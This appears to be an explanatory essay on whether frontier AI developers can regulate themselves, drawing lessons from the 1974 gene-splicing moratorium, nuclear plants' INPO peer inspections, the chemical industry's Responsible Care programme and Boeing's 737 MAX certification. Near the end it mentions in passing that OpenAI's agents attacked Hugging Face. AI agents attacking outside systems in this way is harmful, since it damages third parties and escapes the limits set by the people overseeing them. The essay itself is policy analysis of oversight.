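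The companies that signed the White House accord will face this problem sooner. The Super Intelligence Force has told developers to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, months before California is due to publish its criteria for auditors' qualifications and independence.

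## Self-regulation in gene splicing, nuclear power, chemicals and aviation

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has reasons to be lenient, but people in other dangerous fields have sometimes policed themselves well. Molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments in 1974, and American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants for more than 40 years. Chemical companies and Boeing did worse under formally similar arrangements.

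### The gene-splicing moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. To copy it, they usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The paper asked only for caution in experiments with DNA from animal cells.

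The 11 signatories included people who would otherwise have been doing this work, such as Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped to invent the method. The signatories admitted that they were acting on a potential risk, with few data, and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile research. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

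Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this means only that no violation came to light. The halt ended after seven months, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most experiments with precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, banning a few experiments and setting containment levels for the rest. The guidelines applied to the researchers it funded.

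The halt was unusually easy to keep. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and the people who ran them knew each other. American researchers mostly depended on public grants, which they could lose if they ignored their funder. A scientist who broke the moratorium also couldn't get credit for a discovery without publishing it, which would reveal the violation. The date of the meeting gave everyone a rough idea of how long they would have to wait.

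There was also little money at stake yet. According to the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), nobody had found a practical application for the new techniques. Stanford University applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method during the moratorium, but Boyer didn't co-found Genentech, the first big company in the field, until April 1976. The NIH guidelines didn't bind companies that took no NIH money. If the first alarm had come five years later, the signatories would have been asking investors to wait as well as colleagues.

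Critics still disagree about what Asilomar achieved. The organisers treated safety as a problem of containment and left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. Nearly all the decision-makers were scientists, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, also temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. James Watson, by contrast, came to regret signing the 1974 letter because the feared dangers didn't appear and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years.

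Watson's complaint seems weaker, since nobody knew in 1974 that the experiments would prove fairly safe, and seven months was a short time to wait to find out more. Kennedy's is harder to answer, because being well qualified to judge whether a bacterium could escape gave the scientists no special right to decide which risks the public should accept.

### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside strict federal rules. Two months after the commission reported, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees calls INPO a surprising success of self-regulation. The title refers to the utilities' position after the accident, when one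 careless company could ruin the business for all of them.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gave the fullest description of how INPO works when it studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. An inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant. INPO matched industry salaries to attract good people, and its 2010 budget was $99 million, about ten times what the US government's AI testing center gets.

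Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. The utilities' shared insurer could also see the grades, and it charged better plants lower premiums. No utility had tried to leave INPO. One that left would have had to show the insurer that it had found equally good oversight, and would probably have lost its coverage.

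INPO also collects data between inspections. Operators can compare one reactor with another or with the whole industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

Claims Journal (2010) credited the executives' involvement and the private reviews, rather than federal authority or penalties. Michael Morris, who chaired the utility American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear reactors and knew less about his coal-fired units. But the case that established INPO's reputation suggests that federal authority mattered greatly. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors but got no satisfactory response. The plant shut down only in March 1987, when the federal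 Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered it to. An INPO panel then harshly criticised the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

Private pressure had therefore failed for more than two years before the regulator stepped in, although INPO's criticism did a lot to get the managers removed afterwards. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox use the phrase in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) to explain why INPO did better than most self-regulatory bodies.

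It is hard to tell how much safer INPO has made the plants. No American reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, but even if meltdowns happened once every 16 years on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the 47 years since. The industry also had a near miss in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO's inspections nor the NRC's had caught the damage. More common events provide better evidence. According to the oil spill commission, automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because federal rules also became stricter in the same period.

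Two features of the business made it easier for nuclear utilities to cooperate. Safer plants are usually more profitable, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, as INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho (2026) in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. And government regulation limited competition between utilities, so one could lend its engineers to another without losing customers.

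New reactor companies are now testing this arrangement. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo, which has support from OpenAI's Sam Altman, hopes to join, but an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. The new companies have less reason to cooperate than the utilities did in 1979, because most have never run a plant and haven't seen INPO save anyone money. The NRC also plans fewer inspections, which its chairman justifies by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That reasoning is risky if the culture is strong partly because the NRC backs it up.

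### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s, and people didn't distinguish between companies. The industry's main American trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes covered more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to preparing for emergencies.

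The programme had almost no way to make companies do anything. Each company chose its own targets, so it could satisfy the pollution code by redesigning a factory or by using less office paper. It then assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association, which had never expelled a member for falling short. An association board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for the weak enforcement, because it often limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

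King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner anyway. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that factories must report to the federal government. Chemicals differ enormously in how toxic they are, so King and Lenox weighted each one:

$$E_{it} = \sum_c w_c\, e_{cit}$$

Here *e* is the number of pounds of chemical *c* that facility *i* released in year *t*. The weight *w* is one divided by the smallest accidental spill, in pounds, that a company must report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each facility's total with the total expected for its size and branch of the industry.

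Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members in 1990, when the programme began. After that, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it hadn't helped. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so its trade association could truthfully report progress even though the programme achieved little.

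Later research found a bigger problem with pollution but also a benefit. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kind of company that joins. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by 4% a year across the sample, so the increase cancelled out more than three years of progress.

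The same economists found that members had fewer accidents. The main estimate in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) is a reduction of 69%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A different statistical method gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents a year for every 100 plants, which would be about 15% from the same starting point. Both methods show a reduction, but its size is very uncertain.

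The contrast probably arises because an explosion damages the company's own factory and makes the news, while neighbours suffer most of the harm from routine pollution. Companies may follow a voluntary code where it saves them money and neglect it where the savings go to others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists two further weaknesses that fit the evidence. Poor performers can join to improve their image (adverse selection), and members can do less once they can claim membership (moral hazard).

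In 2002 the industry told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). From 2005 it adopted the obvious remedy of outside checks, requiring members to get third-party certification. King has written in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox helped the programme achieve its promise.

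The studies so far have not found that third-party certification reduces pollution or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change to third-party certification and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. Certification could still have had an effect too small for these studies to detect. But confirming that a company has a system for managing pollution doesn't establish that it pollutes less, just as checking only that an AI developer has followed its own safety framework wouldn't establish that its AI is safer.

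### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design is safe, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. In January 2011, seven months before Boeing launched the 737 MAX, the oil spill commission praised this arrangement as a good example of government and industry sharing experts. Under this arrangement, major accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, even though there were at least ten times as many flights.

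The FAA used to appoint individual engineers to act on its behalf, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed the employees who did this work. An FAA office with a few dozen staff supervised about 1,500 of them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In a September 2020 report, the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee blamed commercial pressure from a new Airbus model, Boeing's mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react, Boeing's concealment of information, and weak supervision by the FAA.

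A simulator test in 2012 shows how delegation broke down. A Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the agency never heard of it. These employees had good reason to be careful about what they said, as 39% of respondents to a 2016 internal survey reported undue pressure from the company.

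The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, so delegation was only part of the problem. Even a regulator with full legal power and qualified staff can defer to a company it has worked with for decades.

Congress reformed the system in December 2020 but kept it. The year before, the FAA's acting head had said the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. Under the new law, the FAA approves each person a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf and assigns its own specialists to advise them. Managers who interfere with these representatives' work can face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose details of safety-critical systems, and the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature.

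These changes deal directly with what went wrong, but the employees still work for Boeing. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation against them, but that some remained, for instance through pay decisions.

### What frontier AI has and lacks

In an article from the Tuck School of Business, King says effective programmes share three things: an outside threat that disciplines members, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules. The four histories suggest that restraint is also easier when a failure at one company hurts the rest, when slowing down doesn't lose customers to a rival, and when everyone can tell whether someone has broken the rule.

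| Condition | Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Nuclear power | Chemicals, before 2005 | Boeing, before 2020 | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider can punish | Yes, the funder | Yes, regulator and insurer | Barely | Yes, but it deferred | Partly |
| Impartial people check conduct | No | Yes | No | No | At one developer |
| One failure hurts everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes, through reputation | Partly | Partly |
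| Restraint costs little business | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The rule is clear | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly | Rarely |
| A forum revises the rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Governments can punish frontier developers for what they sell more easily than for what they do in their laboratories. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale, and the US Commerce Department briefly forced Claude Fable 5 off the market, but neither has a clear power to stop a training run the way the NRC could stop Peach Bottom. No developer is known to need an insurer's approval to train a model. Relying on voluntary supervision in the meantime is risky, as an example from finance shows. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later, after the failure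 of Bear Stearns, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

Impartial checking has improved the most. METR's evaluators inside Anthropic can publish their findings, which INPO's inspectors can't. But INPO inspects every operator by the same method, so executives learn how their plants compare with others. METR's staff can't make that comparison from inside one company. AI developers would also struggle to copy INPO's use of inspectors from rival firms, since Anthropic won't routinely show even METR its models' architecture. Other developers usually have an arrangement closer to Boeing's, in which their own staff run the tests and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

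An accident at one AI developer harms the others only to a limited extent. Three Mile Island kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for three decades, but after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's reported revenue continued to rise and its rivals kept launching models. A much worse accident might lead the companies to regulate themselves jointly, but they would then be acting after the harm, as the nuclear industry did with INPO and the chemical industry did with Responsible Care, while only the biologists working on gene splicing acted before such an accident.

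Frontier AI differs most from the two successes in how strongly its developers compete. The biologists had nothing to sell, and the utilities weren't fighting over customers. A frontier developer that stopped alone for seven months, the length of the gene-splicing moratorium, would usually lose any lead it had and fall behind. In this respect the developers resemble Boeing, which was trying to catch up with Airbus. The number of companies isn't the obstacle, because only three have led the field, compared with the 26 utilities in INPO.

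The rules for AI are also vaguer than the ones that worked. A biologist in 1974 could read a colleague's paper and see whether it described one of the two deferred types of experiment. Almost none of the AI companies that have published safety frameworks say when they would pause, so there is often nothing to compare their conduct with. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is clearer, although Anthropic decides which models it applies to.

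Developers can revise the rules through channels such as the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice and their own talks on safety. It is less clear whether a body can write demanding standards while its members lobby against regulation. The oil spill commission found that the American Petroleum Institute had tried to do both, and an industry representative said its safety standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every company could already meet. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate, often while working for the same companies. OpenAI lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act and later helped to shape the Code that puts the Act into practice.
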